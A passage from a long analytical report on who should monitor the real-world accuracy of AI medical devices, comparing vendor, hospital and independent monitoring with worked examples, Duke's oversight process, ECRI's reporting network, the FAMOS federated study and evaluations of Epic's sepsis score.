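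The paper models the evaluation of these devices on that of doctors, who train, obtain a licence, work under supervision and are later re-evaluated. Lenz notes that this model also includes public reporting. The FDA was also considering how much control to keep over changes, from requiring only a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorising each change before it takes effect. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*, a law firm's summary, points out that a manufacturer may have to monitor the underlying AI model as well as its own. That could be hard for a small vendor that rents the underlying model from a much larger company.

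On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to act on these ideas.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, compared with just over 100 on the 2025 request. Provider groups again wanted developers to take responsibility for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepted that post-market controls should grow with risk but objected to sharp lines between categories. It argued that companies will design products to stay just under a line if a small difference in how the FDA describes a product brings a much heavier burden. The American Medical Association also called for oversight based on risk.

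The commenters disagree about who should be accountable for the results, a question the FDA left open in its paper. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to provide updates.

### The cost to small vendors

Monitoring has fixed costs, such as data agreements, secure transfer and staff to match outputs with diagnoses, and a company with five customers has far fewer buyers to spread them across than one with 500. Coleman and Pencina, in their paper for the Paragon Health Institute, warn that surveillance will not spread widely if it costs too much or burdens staff, and they want companies to have incentives to take part. Hospitals would probably bear some of the expense. The AHA complains in its letter that vendors have often passed the FDA's application fees on to customers through higher prices, and they could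 do the same with monitoring costs.

The burden depends a good deal on what the law requires. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, the vendor of the image reader needs roughly 140 confirmed bleeds. The imaginary hospital sees that many in under six months. Most of the work is matching some 4,600 radiologists' reports to the product's output, and a vendor could draw the reports from several hospitals. Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding AI in radiology*, favour collecting performance metrics across larger populations in this way, partly to spare users the work. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* describes a paper in which a group that includes an Oxford researcher proposes requiring developers to build feedback tools into the product's screens. That would add little to the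 burden, though busy users who see only the flags will report false alarms more readily than misses.

Pooling results across hospitals can hide poor performance at one of them. Suppose five hospitals with equal numbers of bleeds use the same product, and its sensitivity is 92% at four of them and 75% at the fifth. The vendor would truthfully report about 89%, which would give the fifth hospital no reason to worry. A national figure can show that a product works on the whole, but a hospital needs more than that to know how well it works for its own patients.

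### Whether published figures would mislead

Critics also doubt that buyers could compare published figures. The hypothetical image reader's positive predictive value more than halved when it moved to a clinic with fewer bleeds, so a vendor that sells mainly to trauma centres would look better than a rival with an identical product in outpatient clinics. Regulators could reduce the problem by making vendors publish the number of cases, the share of patients with the condition and the confidence interval next to each figure. Comparing a product with its own baseline instead of with its rivals, as the European radiologists propose, would also help. Neither remedy adjusts for how hard the cases are, so a league table would still be unreliable.

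Publication could also put the vendors that look hardest for errors at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies sell equally good image readers that each miss 30 of 300 bleeds. One company checks every unflagged scan against the radiologist's final reading, finds all 30 misses and publishes a sensitivity of 90%. The other relies on complaints, hears of only 10 misses and publishes 96%. A hospital that trusted these figures would buy from the second company, which would give the first a reason to check less.

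This is a good reason to regulate how vendors measure performance before the figures go public. A rule could specify how vendors must sample unflagged cases and who decides what the patient had, and the FDA could collect results privately for a year or two to see whether vendors' methods agree. The AHA's request for standards would fit this approach. Patients would wait longer for performance figures, but the notices Noyes asked for, telling them when AI is involved in their care and when a model has changed, do not depend on sensitivity calculations and could start immediately.

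## The view that each hospital should monitor the products it uses

A hospital can measure how well a product works for its own patients, as some academic centres already do. The American Hospital Association would rather vendors did this work, so the case for local monitoring comes mainly from clinicians and from specialists inside the larger health systems.

Supporters of this view argue that a hospital already holds the radiologists' final readings, the blood cultures and the discharge diagnoses, which a vendor can see only under a data agreement. Its staff also know things the records leave out, such as a change the night shift made to its scanning protocol. A hospital often chooses the alert threshold and always decides who receives the alert. It can also switch the product off within hours, long before a vendor could release a correction. And it owes its patients a duty of care, whatever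 the vendor has promised. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from Duke University, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) describe managing risks to patients as both an ethical and a legal obligation of health systems.

Local monitoring can also cover products that the FDA does not regulate. If a note-writing tool falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, the hospital may be the only party besides the vendor that can check its drafts.

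### Monitoring one product, step by step

When the imaginary hospital buys its image reader for head scans, it first adds the product to a list of all the AI tools in use, with the version and intended users. Joyce and colleagues recommend such a searchable inventory because tools can otherwise enter clinical practice unnoticed. AI features added in updates to software the hospital already owns are especially easy to miss.

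The hospital then runs a silent trial, in which the software reads every head scan but nobody treating the patients sees the results. Three months would bring about 2,500 scans and 75 bleeds, enough to reveal a large mismatch with the vendor's figures but not a small one. A silent trial is even more useful for a sepsis score, because a visible alert can prompt early treatment that makes a correct alert look false. *DEPLOYR* describes silent trials at Stanford Health Care of 12 models that predicted laboratory results. It concludes that such trials are necessary because the models' accuracy on live patients differed from estimates based on past records. Stanford had built those models itself, whereas a hospital testing a commercial product may need the vendor's help to hide the output.

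The hospital can also use the trial to choose the threshold. In the earlier example, lowering it produced about 45 more false flags for each extra bleed found. That might be acceptable at a trauma centre with radiologists on duty all night but not at a hospital with one radiologist on call. Some vendors fix the threshold, so the hospital can only accept it or decline the product.

Joyce and colleagues want each product in use to have two owners, a clinician who knows how the tool fits into patients' care and a technical owner who understands the software. They think a vendor's product still needs a technical owner inside the hospital, and some health systems appoint someone from the IT department. They also want a separate team to oversee the owners, with as little overlap as possible between the two groups. A doctor who argued for buying an image reader, for example, may be reluctant to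 find that it has stopped working.

The owners then repeat the measurement on a schedule, perhaps every quarter for a product that looks for bleeds. Joyce and colleagues would accept user feedback and occasional reviews for low-risk tools. International radiology societies have recommended re-evaluating imaging AI at least once a year. A new scanner or a software update should prompt an extra check. Between checks, the hospital can watch for changes in the input data, the patient population and the product's output, all of which the Norwegian Directorate of Health lists for tracking. Draft notes need a different approach. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, warns that the usual measures do not suit generated text, and suggests structured review by clinicians while better methods develop.

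Before going live, the hospital should also set the threshold that will trigger a review. Suppose it investigates whenever sensitivity over a quarter falls below 85%. If true sensitivity stays at 90%, chance alone will trigger at least one investigation in about one year out of four. If true sensitivity drops to 80%, the rule will detect the drop in the first quarter about 84% of the time. A result below the threshold should therefore lead the hospital to examine the missed scans rather than automatically shut the product down.

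If the review finds a real fault, someone needs the authority to act on it. Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, a non-profit that evaluates medical devices, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes between overriding one result, suspending the product across a unit and deciding that it is safe to restart, and different people may hold each power. The hospital also needs a way to work without the product. With the image reader this is easy, since radiologists can go back to the old queue, but it would be much harder for a hospital that had cut staff because the software was doing part of their work.

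The last step is to send the hospital's figures to the vendor, which must handle them as a complaint under the quality rules. Local measurement can therefore trigger duties that would otherwise not apply until someone was injured. If nobody was hurt, a report to the FDA is optional.

### Duke's oversight process

Duke Health, Duke University's health system in North Carolina, has run a programme much like this, called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, since January 2021. According to Duke Health, a committee keeps an inventory of AI tools and evaluates them at checkpoints from development or purchase through to routine use. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (2022) that the programme was managing 52 models.

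Duke requires every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care there to be registered, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. This includes fixed rules taken from clinical guidelines, so Duke's list covers many products that the FDA would not treat as devices. The process has four phases, including a silent evaluation, according to the systematic review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*.

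Two of Duke's draft forms for fast-track reviews indicate what evidence the committee expects. On Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a team reports how the tool performed on new patients, including a check against the charts of a small, representative group. The team also proposes which measures to monitor, how often, and when to update or retire the tool. For FDA-cleared products, the form adds validation results from a test environment and calibration data. Once the tool is in use, teams complete the *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024), which calls for a current monitoring report on performance, clinical impact and adoption.

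The forms set no minimum sensitivity and no fixed interval between measurements. That is sensible for a committee that oversees both simple rules and neural networks, but an outsider cannot tell from the forms how far a product's performance may decline before Duke acts. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper proposing an automated alternative, classes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review and its method of detecting drift as "not specified". Stressing that gap helps the paper's case for its own system, but the forms do leave it open.

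Duke has a more detailed process for handling incidents. Staff can mark an ordinary patient safety report as involving AI. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the tool's owners in the usual investigation. Dashboards track the reports by severity, product and location. This account comes from Joyce and colleagues, including Nicoleta Economou, who directs the programme.

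All of this binds only people who work at Duke. Other health systems have their own processes, which often give more attention to the purchase than to the years afterwards. Joyce and colleagues report that at Bryan Health in Nebraska, the clinical, IT and security, legal, quality and data groups each have a 12-question assessment for proposed tools. In March 2026, Bryan Health was still defining how it would monitor the tools after deployment.

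### Guides for other hospitals

The Health AI Partnership, a group of health systems and other organisations that includes Duke, publishes guides for hospitals that want a similar process. *Organizational Governance of AI* (Hasan and Sendak, 2024), a set of teaching slides from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, presents the adoption of AI as a series of stages and decision points. The guides cover the process from deciding whether the hospital has a problem that AI could help solve to monitoring the product and updating or retiring it. They are advisory, so a hospital can follow the chapters on buying a product and skip the one on monitoring it without facing any consequence from the Partnership.

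The Joint Commission has more influence because it is the largest accreditor of US hospitals, many of which use its accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions. It says it evaluates more than 23,000 organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). In September 2025 it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that develops good practice for medical AI.

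*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, includes ongoing quality monitoring as one of its seven elements. It recommends that hospitals regularly validate and test their tools, compare outputs with known values, assess relevant outcomes and build a dashboard. It also recommends checking tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. The guidance covers administrative software as well as medical devices, so it is broader than the FDA's rules, but it doesn't specify a frequency, sample size or limit. A hospital may have a vendor do the monitoring, provided the two discuss who is responsible when they negotiate the contract.

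The two organisations favour voluntary, confidential reporting of incidents to an independent body that can share the lessons without naming the hospital. They argue that this encourages learning without a regulatory burden that might hold back innovation. Confidentiality also means a patient could not find out which hospital had the problem.

The guidance is voluntary. In 2026 CHAI followed it with playbooks that give hospitals templates and baseline controls, and in June the Joint Commission launched a certification based on the same ideas. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation can apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it, and that the programme does not certify individual products. Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first health network to earn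 the certificate, according to its July announcement, *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). The certificate shows that the network has monitoring processes, but not how many bleeds its image-reading AI misses. According to commentary in the National Law Review, the guidance will probably influence future accreditation standards, which would give it much more force.

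The law could also regulate hospitals' use of AI directly. *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* (Zhang, Mattie and colleagues, 2022) proposed regulating the organisations that use the software. Mammography offers an American precedent, since a federal quality programme has long reviewed clinics' equipment, staff and image quality.

### How radiologists monitor AI now

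Radiologists should find local monitoring easier than most doctors do, because they write a report on every scan. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June 2024, ten in Europe and six in the United States. They had approached 36 with experience of AI or an interest in it, of whom three declined and 17 did not reply. Jamie Chow, who conducted the interviews, worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants.

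Ten of the 16 were not monitoring any AI product, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. Much of what they described was therefore pre-use testing, which they expected to adapt for later monitoring. The sample consisted of enthusiasts, so if anything it probably overstates how much monitoring the profession does. It is too small and selective to show what share of departments monitor their products, but it does show what the work involves.

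The usual method was to compare the AI's output on past scans with the radiologist's report by hand. One department had its radiologists add a structured code to each chest X-ray report, which made the comparison easier. Only one participant, in the United States, described using language-processing software to extract the diagnoses from the reports. Others doubted that such software was reliable enough, and one pointed out that it would add its own errors to those of the AI being studied.

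Some departments let radiologists save incorrect cases to a folder or report them through a QR code. A local lead then reviewed the cases and passed them to the vendor. One participant did not consider an agree-or-disagree button to be monitoring, because only some people click it, and those who do tend to record the errors and ignore the correct results. Another said that hospitals buy AI to save radiologists time, so asking for an extra click on every scan defeats the purpose.

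Most participants thought vendors and healthcare providers should share responsibility for monitoring, and several gave providers the larger share because they owe the duty of care. One said that vendors could not be left to "mark their own homework". Vendors varied widely in the help they gave. One American radiologist had received no suggestions for monitoring and had no way to send feedback. Hospitals' privacy rules may also stop vendors from seeing the data. Two participants thought vendors should compensate hospitals for performance data, perhaps with a discount or paid research time.

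These radiologists wanted a check on vendors, but few had time to provide it. Several did the work without time set aside for it, and one did it unpaid. Their experience supports the AHA's complaint about staffing, but it does not show that vendors could do the job alone.

### Objections to leaving it to each hospital

The AHA also objects that hospitals cannot examine the inner workings of the products they buy. A hospital can measure accuracy without this access, for example by counting missed bleeds, much as a laboratory can test an analyser with samples of known concentration. If sensitivity falls after an update, the hospital can suspend the product or ask for the old version back, but only the vendor can find the cause and correct it.

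The hospital also has to know when a product has been updated. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to require vendors to flag any new version that might affect safety. England's National Health Service advises buyers to ask, before they sign, how a vendor will deal with drift beyond a margin the buyer accepts (*Can you manage and maintain this product after you adopt it*). A large hospital system can insist on such terms, but CHCANYS, the association of community health centres in New York State, points out that small centres often have too little negotiating power with vendors to do so.

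Another objection is that one hospital sees too few cases. This is true of small changes and rare conditions, but even a hospital with 30 bleeds a year could notice that the product had stopped processing images from a new scanner or had begun to flag a third of all patients. Neither observation requires confirmed bleeds. The hospital could also rerun a fixed set of old scans after each update to check that the new version performs no worse than the old one. To detect a slow decline in performance, it would have to pool its results with other sites.

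Critics add that a thousand hospitals checking the same product would repeat much of the same work. Some of that repetition is useful, since each hospital has its own patients, scanners and threshold. But not every hospital needs to write its own protocol or build its own software to match flags to diagnoses, and small hospitals could borrow both. In the interviews, one British radiologist wanted the regional networks through which hospitals share imaging services to oversee AI, so that individual hospitals would not be overstretched. Another participant suggested that the networks could build shared sets of scans with known diagnoses for regular testing.

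Hospitals can share tools more easily than bad results. If the imaginary hospital finds that its image reader fails on a new scanner, the next hospital to buy that scanner would benefit from knowing, but Price sees no obvious route for passing this information on. The hospital may also fear that a patient's lawyer will read its findings. Joyce and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider liability protection for hospitals that share what they learn about AI safety. Without it, a hospital that monitors carefully may create evidence against itself that a less careful hospital never has to produce.

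## The view that an independent body should monitor

Supporters of independent monitoring think a body that neither makes nor uses the product should collect results from many hospitals and share its findings with all of them, so that the next buyer learns about a fault one hospital has found.

An independent body has no product to sell, so its figures should be easier to trust than a vendor's. It would also see more cases. Suppose 20 small hospitals each see 30 bleeds a year, and the image reader they all use catches 540 of the 600. From the combined cases, the body could estimate the product's sensitivity at between about 87% and 92%, while a single hospital could only place it between about 74% and 97%. Extra cases are most useful soon after launch, when few hospitals have many of their own. Price notes that a substantial fraction of AI device recalls come within a year of clearance, often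 because of software faults, poor fit with clinical work or weaker performance than the developer had found.

An independent body could also compare rival products. If one product finds 90% of bleeds on scans and another finds 85%, a study needs roughly 700 scans with bleeds per product to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Most hospitals buy only one product and will never compare them. An outside body could run both on the same scans, which removes the differences between patients that make league tables unreliable.

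Supporters have proposed or built four kinds of arrangement. Assurance laboratories test products on patient records they hold. Professional registries gather results from hospitals that use the products. Incident reporting relies on staff to describe what went wrong. Federated monitoring leaves patient data at each hospital and shares only summary results.

| Design | Who supplies the data | What it measures | Who sees the results | Who pays |
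|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance laboratory | The vendor supplies the product, the laboratory the patient records | Accuracy on those records | Hospitals and the public, if the laboratory shares its reports | Probably vendors or government |
| Professional registry | Hospitals that join | Agreement with the specialist's final report | Each hospital, beside figures for its peers | Mainly hospitals |
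| Incident reporting | Staff who notice a problem | Individual failures, not accuracy | The person who reported, and others if investigators issue a warning | The non-profit that runs it |
| Federated monitoring | Each hospital's own systems | Depends on the system; often signs of change | Each hospital and a central team | Probably hospitals |

### Assurance laboratories

In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in JAMA in January 2024, Nigam Shah, John Halamka, Suchi Saria and colleagues proposed a public-private partnership to support a network of laboratories. The laboratories would test products by agreed methods and share reports on their performance. Officials from the FDA and the federal office for health information technology were among the co-authors.

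In such a scheme, the maker of an image-reading AI would give a laboratory access to its product. The laboratory would run the product on thousands of head scans that the company had never seen, drawn from several health systems, and report the product's sensitivity by age, sex and type of scanner. Before buying, a small hospital could read the report instead of running its own three-month silent trial. The laboratory could then run the same test on rival products.

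Laboratory testing works better as a check before purchase than as monitoring, because a locked product would give the same results on the same scans until the vendor updated it. The laboratory would need a steady supply of recent scans from hospitals to detect drift, and even then it would not know which threshold each hospital had chosen. The JAMA proposal also included following products over time and across sites, but this depends on hospitals sending data.

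The Coalition for Health AI, which several people who wrote the proposal helped found, took up the idea and planned to certify laboratories. Its members include technology companies and large health systems, some of which develop AI products themselves. Critics objected that these members would help set the tests for their own products and those of smaller competitors. Republican members of the House raised the issue with federal officials in 2024, and in 2025 the federal health department, under a new administration, publicly criticised the coalition.

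The conflict of interest is hard to avoid because the organisations with enough patient records to run a laboratory are mostly large academic health systems that also build AI. Barring all of them would leave few candidates. A narrower rule would stop a health system from testing products in which it has a financial interest, or products that compete directly with them. That would not address the complaint that the same organisations wrote the test.

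The coalition has since had more visible results with its Joint Commission guidance than with laboratories, but a buyer cannot use that guidance to compare the sensitivity of two AI tools that read images.

### The radiologists' registry

The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, monitors products already in use. Participating sites supply the AI's output, details of the scan and the radiologist's report. The registry compares the AI's findings with the radiologist's and lets each site compare its results with those of other sites. This helps a site distinguish a local problem from a problem with the product, which no hospital can do using only its own data. If the imaginary hospital's agreement rate fell while other sites' rates held steady, it would have reason to suspect its own scanner or patients. If every site's rate fell in the same month, the vendor's latest update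 would be the more likely cause.

People cannot read every report in a registry this large, so software has to turn the free text into a yes or no. Small errors at that step can greatly distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose the software reads all 300 reports of bleeds correctly but mistakes 1% of the other 9,700 for bleeds. That adds 97 false bleeds, of which the image-reading product will have flagged only about five. Its measured sensitivity would drop from 90% to about 69%, though the product had not changed. The error may be similar at every hospital, so comparisons over time can still work, but the raw figure is not a reliable measure of the product's sensitivity unless someone checks a sample by hand.

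The reference standard is also the opinion of a radiologist who may have seen the AI's answer first. A radiologist who trusts the product too much will agree with its mistakes, and the registry will count them as successes.

### Incident reporting at ECRI

ECRI has run a free and confidential Problem Reporting Network since 1972. In August 2026 it added a route for problems with AI. ECRI asks for reports of wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour, including errors that staff caught before they reached a patient. Its clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, health care providers and regulators. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that reports had begun to arrive, according to Health Data Management.

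Unlike the FDA's system, the network also covers products that are not medical devices, such as note-writing tools. These were the AI products that respondents to a recent ECRI survey encountered most often, at 37%. People filing reports also need to know that AI was involved, and ECRI's *Artificial Intelligence Healthcare Resource Hub* links to a guide on how to tell whether a device uses AI.

The same survey suggests that such a network will miss many errors, because the people whose job is to know about them often can't say whether one happened. Of 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% said they had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. That is about 11 people, so the figure is rough, and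 people who had seen an error may have been more likely to respond.

ECRI complains that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs. Its own network can't measure that rate either, for the same reason MAUDE can't. The network's strength is finding causes. An engineer who reads reports of missed bleeds from three hospitals with the same new scanner may see the link, even if each hospital attributed its own miss to chance.

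Incident reports also miss good results, which Price argues health systems should share along with errors. If one hospital's image reader catches far more small bleeds after a change in scanning protocol, nobody files a report. A registry would record the improvement, and other hospitals could copy the change.

### ECRI's contract with the FDA

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real-world use. Yesil (2026) gives the main terms in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. ECRI will set up an advisory group of US hospitals and analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. The results will go into public dashboards and independent evaluation reports. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027.

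Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI website, describes the project as building infrastructure rather than immediate enforcement. If the 12 months begin when recruitment ends, the first full year of data will not be ready until spring 2028. In November, Schabacker described the work as developing a framework with hospitals and did not give a contract value or timetable or name the participants.

The plan comes closer to measuring accuracy than ECRI's reporting network does, and public dashboards would go further than the AHA's request that vendors inform their own users. The dashboards would help buyers choose a product if they gave each named product's sensitivity, its number of confirmed bleeds and the spread between hospitals, instead of a single figure such as 90% for "head scan software".

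The FDA has used outside organisations for surveillance before. MyChesCo's *ISMP Awarded FDA Contract to Strengthen Medication Safety Surveillance* describes a contract under which an ECRI subsidiary, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, gives the agency access to anonymous reports of medication errors. Sharing existing reports is much easier than matching AI outputs to diagnoses. The national device surveillance system is a less encouraging precedent. Medtech Insight's *MDIC Snags $3m For FDA Real-World Evidence Coordinating Center* reports that the FDA started the system with a $3 million award to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium for a coordinating centre. In 2024, the agency was still preparing to use the system for its first two devices.

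### Federated monitoring and the FAMOS study

Hospitals are often reluctant to send patient data to an outsider, and privacy rules may forbid it. Federated monitoring avoids most of this problem because each hospital runs the calculation on its own data and shares only the results. For example, if an AI tool flags 270 of 300 bleeds at one hospital and 75 of 100 at another, the hospitals send only those four numbers to a monitoring centre. The centre can then calculate a pooled sensitivity of about 86% and see that the tool is doing worse at the second hospital. The AUROC is harder to combine because it compares patients' scores with one another, and those scores are held at different hospitals. Very small counts can also identify someone, so the centre may have to withhold figures based on one or two patients.

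Those counts still require a reference standard at every hospital. A British system called FAMOS doesn't need one and instead monitors for signs of change. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system at two large NHS institutions, using two commercial products that look for abnormalities on chest X-rays. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes FAMOS, so the test was independent of the products' vendors but not of the monitoring system's maker.

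The team took X-rays from before September 2024, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, and ran them through both products inside each hospital's network. Only summary results left each hospital, and they reached a central dashboard in 20 seconds on average. The platform tracked the incoming X-rays, the products' findings, and how often human readers agreed with those findings.

The software converted each X-ray into a long list of numbers, compressed the list to 27 dimensions and measured how far each image lay from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site as unusual. The team set the cut-off from the same X-rays in a way that would flag a little under a tenth of almost any batch, so the count alone is weak evidence of a problem. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of the flagged images had something wrong with them, although their breakdown covers 66 images, which would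 be 85%. Poor positioning was the most common problem, affecting 43 images. Another 16 showed implants or medical devices, which retaking the X-ray would not fix. The team did not report how many unflagged images had similar problems, so it is hard to know how well the method separates good images from bad.

In live use, the hospital would fix the cut-off and check whether the share of new images above it rises. A jump from 9% to 25% after the hospital bought a new scanner would be a good reason to investigate.

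The team tracked the findings with cumulative sum charts, which keep a running total for each abnormality. Suppose a product normally reports a certain finding in 10% of patients of a given age and sex. The standard formula for detecting a doubling of the odds adds 0.60 to the total for each report of the finding and subtracts about 0.10 for each X-ray without it, though the total never falls below zero. At the usual rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays low. If the odds double, the product reports the finding in about 18% of patients and the total climbs until it crosses a limit. The team used a second chart to detect a halving of the odds. They set each limit using 5,000 simulated runs, so that a stable product would trigger a false alarm about 5% of the time.

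Most charts at the first site stayed within their limits. One product triggered three alarms, for reporting a type of lung opacity too often and two changes in the aorta too rarely. The other triggered one, for reporting masses in the middle of the chest too often. Neither vendor had updated its product. Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts and acknowledge that some alarms may be due to chance. A product that reports 20 findings needs 40 charts, and at a 5% false alarm rate about two would trigger alarms even if nothing were wrong.

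The second site contributed nothing to either of these analyses, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the team extracted its study data after that. Luis and colleagues call the loss an important operational finding, which is fair, because a hospital investigating a patient's injury months later would have faced the same gap. The loss also meant that the study never compared the two sites' X-rays or findings, although comparison across hospitals is a main reason to have a federated system.

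Readers' agreement with the AI was the only signal available from both sites. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months and accepted or rejected the product's output. At the first site, where the readers were experienced radiographers qualified to report on X-rays, agreement started at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second, where they were senior trainee radiologists, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to a little over 80%. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the change varied between readers, with one coming to agree with the AI more often and another less often. No reader crossed the limit that would have triggered an alarm.

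The study's abstract suggests that the rise reflects growing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But according to the body of the paper, the data can't distinguish that from readers learning when the product deserves trust. Without a reference standard, nobody knows whether the extra agreement was correct. Fatigue might also explain part of the difference between the sites, because the radiographers worked in dedicated sessions while the trainees fitted the task around clinical duties and on-call work.

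The agreement measure would also be a poor way to compare rival products, because readers had to accept or reject a product's output as a whole. If readers agreed with each finding 98% of the time, a product that listed five findings would get full agreement on about 90% of X-rays, while one that listed 20 would get it on only about 67%.

FAMOS shows that a hospital can run this kind of monitoring on two companies' products at once without sending out patient records. This is especially useful for hospitals that can't afford a separate system for each vendor. But the study used old X-rays, and the readers' decisions affected no patients. The team did not test whether the alarms would catch a known fault, such as a run of images from a badly set scanner, so the study does not estimate how often FAMOS would miss a real decline. Accuracy could change while the pattern of outputs stays the same.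 The study also did not cover what staff would do after an alarm or what the system would cost to run.

### Who controls the independent body

Whoever pays a monitor gains some influence over it. A laboratory that depends on vendors' fees may lose customers if it fails their products. Charging hospitals avoids that conflict but excludes the small hospitals that most need help. Government money depends on the next budget, and searching for faults is hard to fund under any of these arrangements. To reduce the laboratories' conflict of interest, vendors could pay into a common fund that assigns each product to a laboratory at random, so that no vendor could choose a lenient one.

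ECRI has a better claim to independence than most. It says it has strict conflict-of-interest rules, and its *Independent Device Evaluation* describes hands-on testing that identifies which products outperform others. But ECRI reserves some material for paying members, so some of what it learns about AI does not reach every hospital. FDA-funded public dashboards would not have that restriction.

Members can influence a monitoring body's findings even if none of them are vendors. A registry run by radiologists treats the radiologist's reading as the standard, so it will tend to record disagreements as software errors even when the software was right. Publishing the method and letting outsiders recheck a sample of disagreements would limit this bias, but it would add to the cost because someone has to decide who was right.

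### Confidentiality

US law already offers some of the protection that Joyce and colleagues suggested for hospitals that share what they learn. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send safety information to a federally listed patient safety organisation, and courts generally can't force anyone to disclose it. ECRI operates one, which is separate from the Problem Reporting Network and has gathered more than 8 million reports of safety events. The protection has limits and does not cover a patient's ordinary medical record.

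A monitor can name the product while keeping the hospital anonymous. Other hospitals mainly need to know the fault, for example that version 4 of an image reader misses small bleeds on a certain scanner. The hospital that discovered the fault would still have to tell its own patients.

### No power to compel

An independent body generally cannot force hospitals to participate, force vendors to supply data, or take a product off the market. The incentives that Coleman and Pencina want for companies would therefore have to reach hospitals too.

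Voluntary membership can also distort the results. Suppose 100 hospitals with equal numbers of bleeds use the same image reader, and 20 of them join a registry. If those 20 are well staffed and get a sensitivity of 92%, while the other 80 get 84%, the registry will report 92%, compared with about 86% across all 100 hospitals. More data from the same 20 hospitals would make the registry's estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

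Regulators and payers could give a monitor the power it lacks. Since 2012, Medicare has covered heart valves implanted through a catheter only if hospitals take part in a national registry, and few hospitals could afford to refuse. It could do the same for AI products that it pays for separately, but hospitals fund much clinical AI out of their general budgets, so Medicare has no separate payment to withhold. For those products, the FDA would have to act through the vendor, for example by accepting participation in a registry as a way to meet a surveillance order. That still wouldn't cover products that aren't medical devices.

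## Whether accuracy differs enough between hospitals to need tracking at each one

Local monitoring takes staff time at every hospital, so its supporters need to show that a product's accuracy varies enough between hospitals to matter. They also need to show that accuracy changes after the first check, because one careful test at the start would be enough to find a fixed difference. Researchers have studied differences between hospitals far more than changes over time. Much of this work concerns Epic's sepsis score, which hundreds of US hospitals use and several teams have tested independently.

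### The first version of Epic's sepsis score

Epic developed its sepsis score on data from 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software recalculates each patient's score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes. Epic told its customers that the score had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, based on tests at three sites.

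In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's health system. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the software flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

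Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the score, and that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team willing to check many patients. The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger, but in making it Epic also concedes that a hospital can't rely on the product as delivered.

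Results from one academic centre might reflect unusual patients, so researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University measured the same version of Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at every hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the score did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to detect among very sick patients, who have abnormal vital signs and laboratory results for many other reasons.

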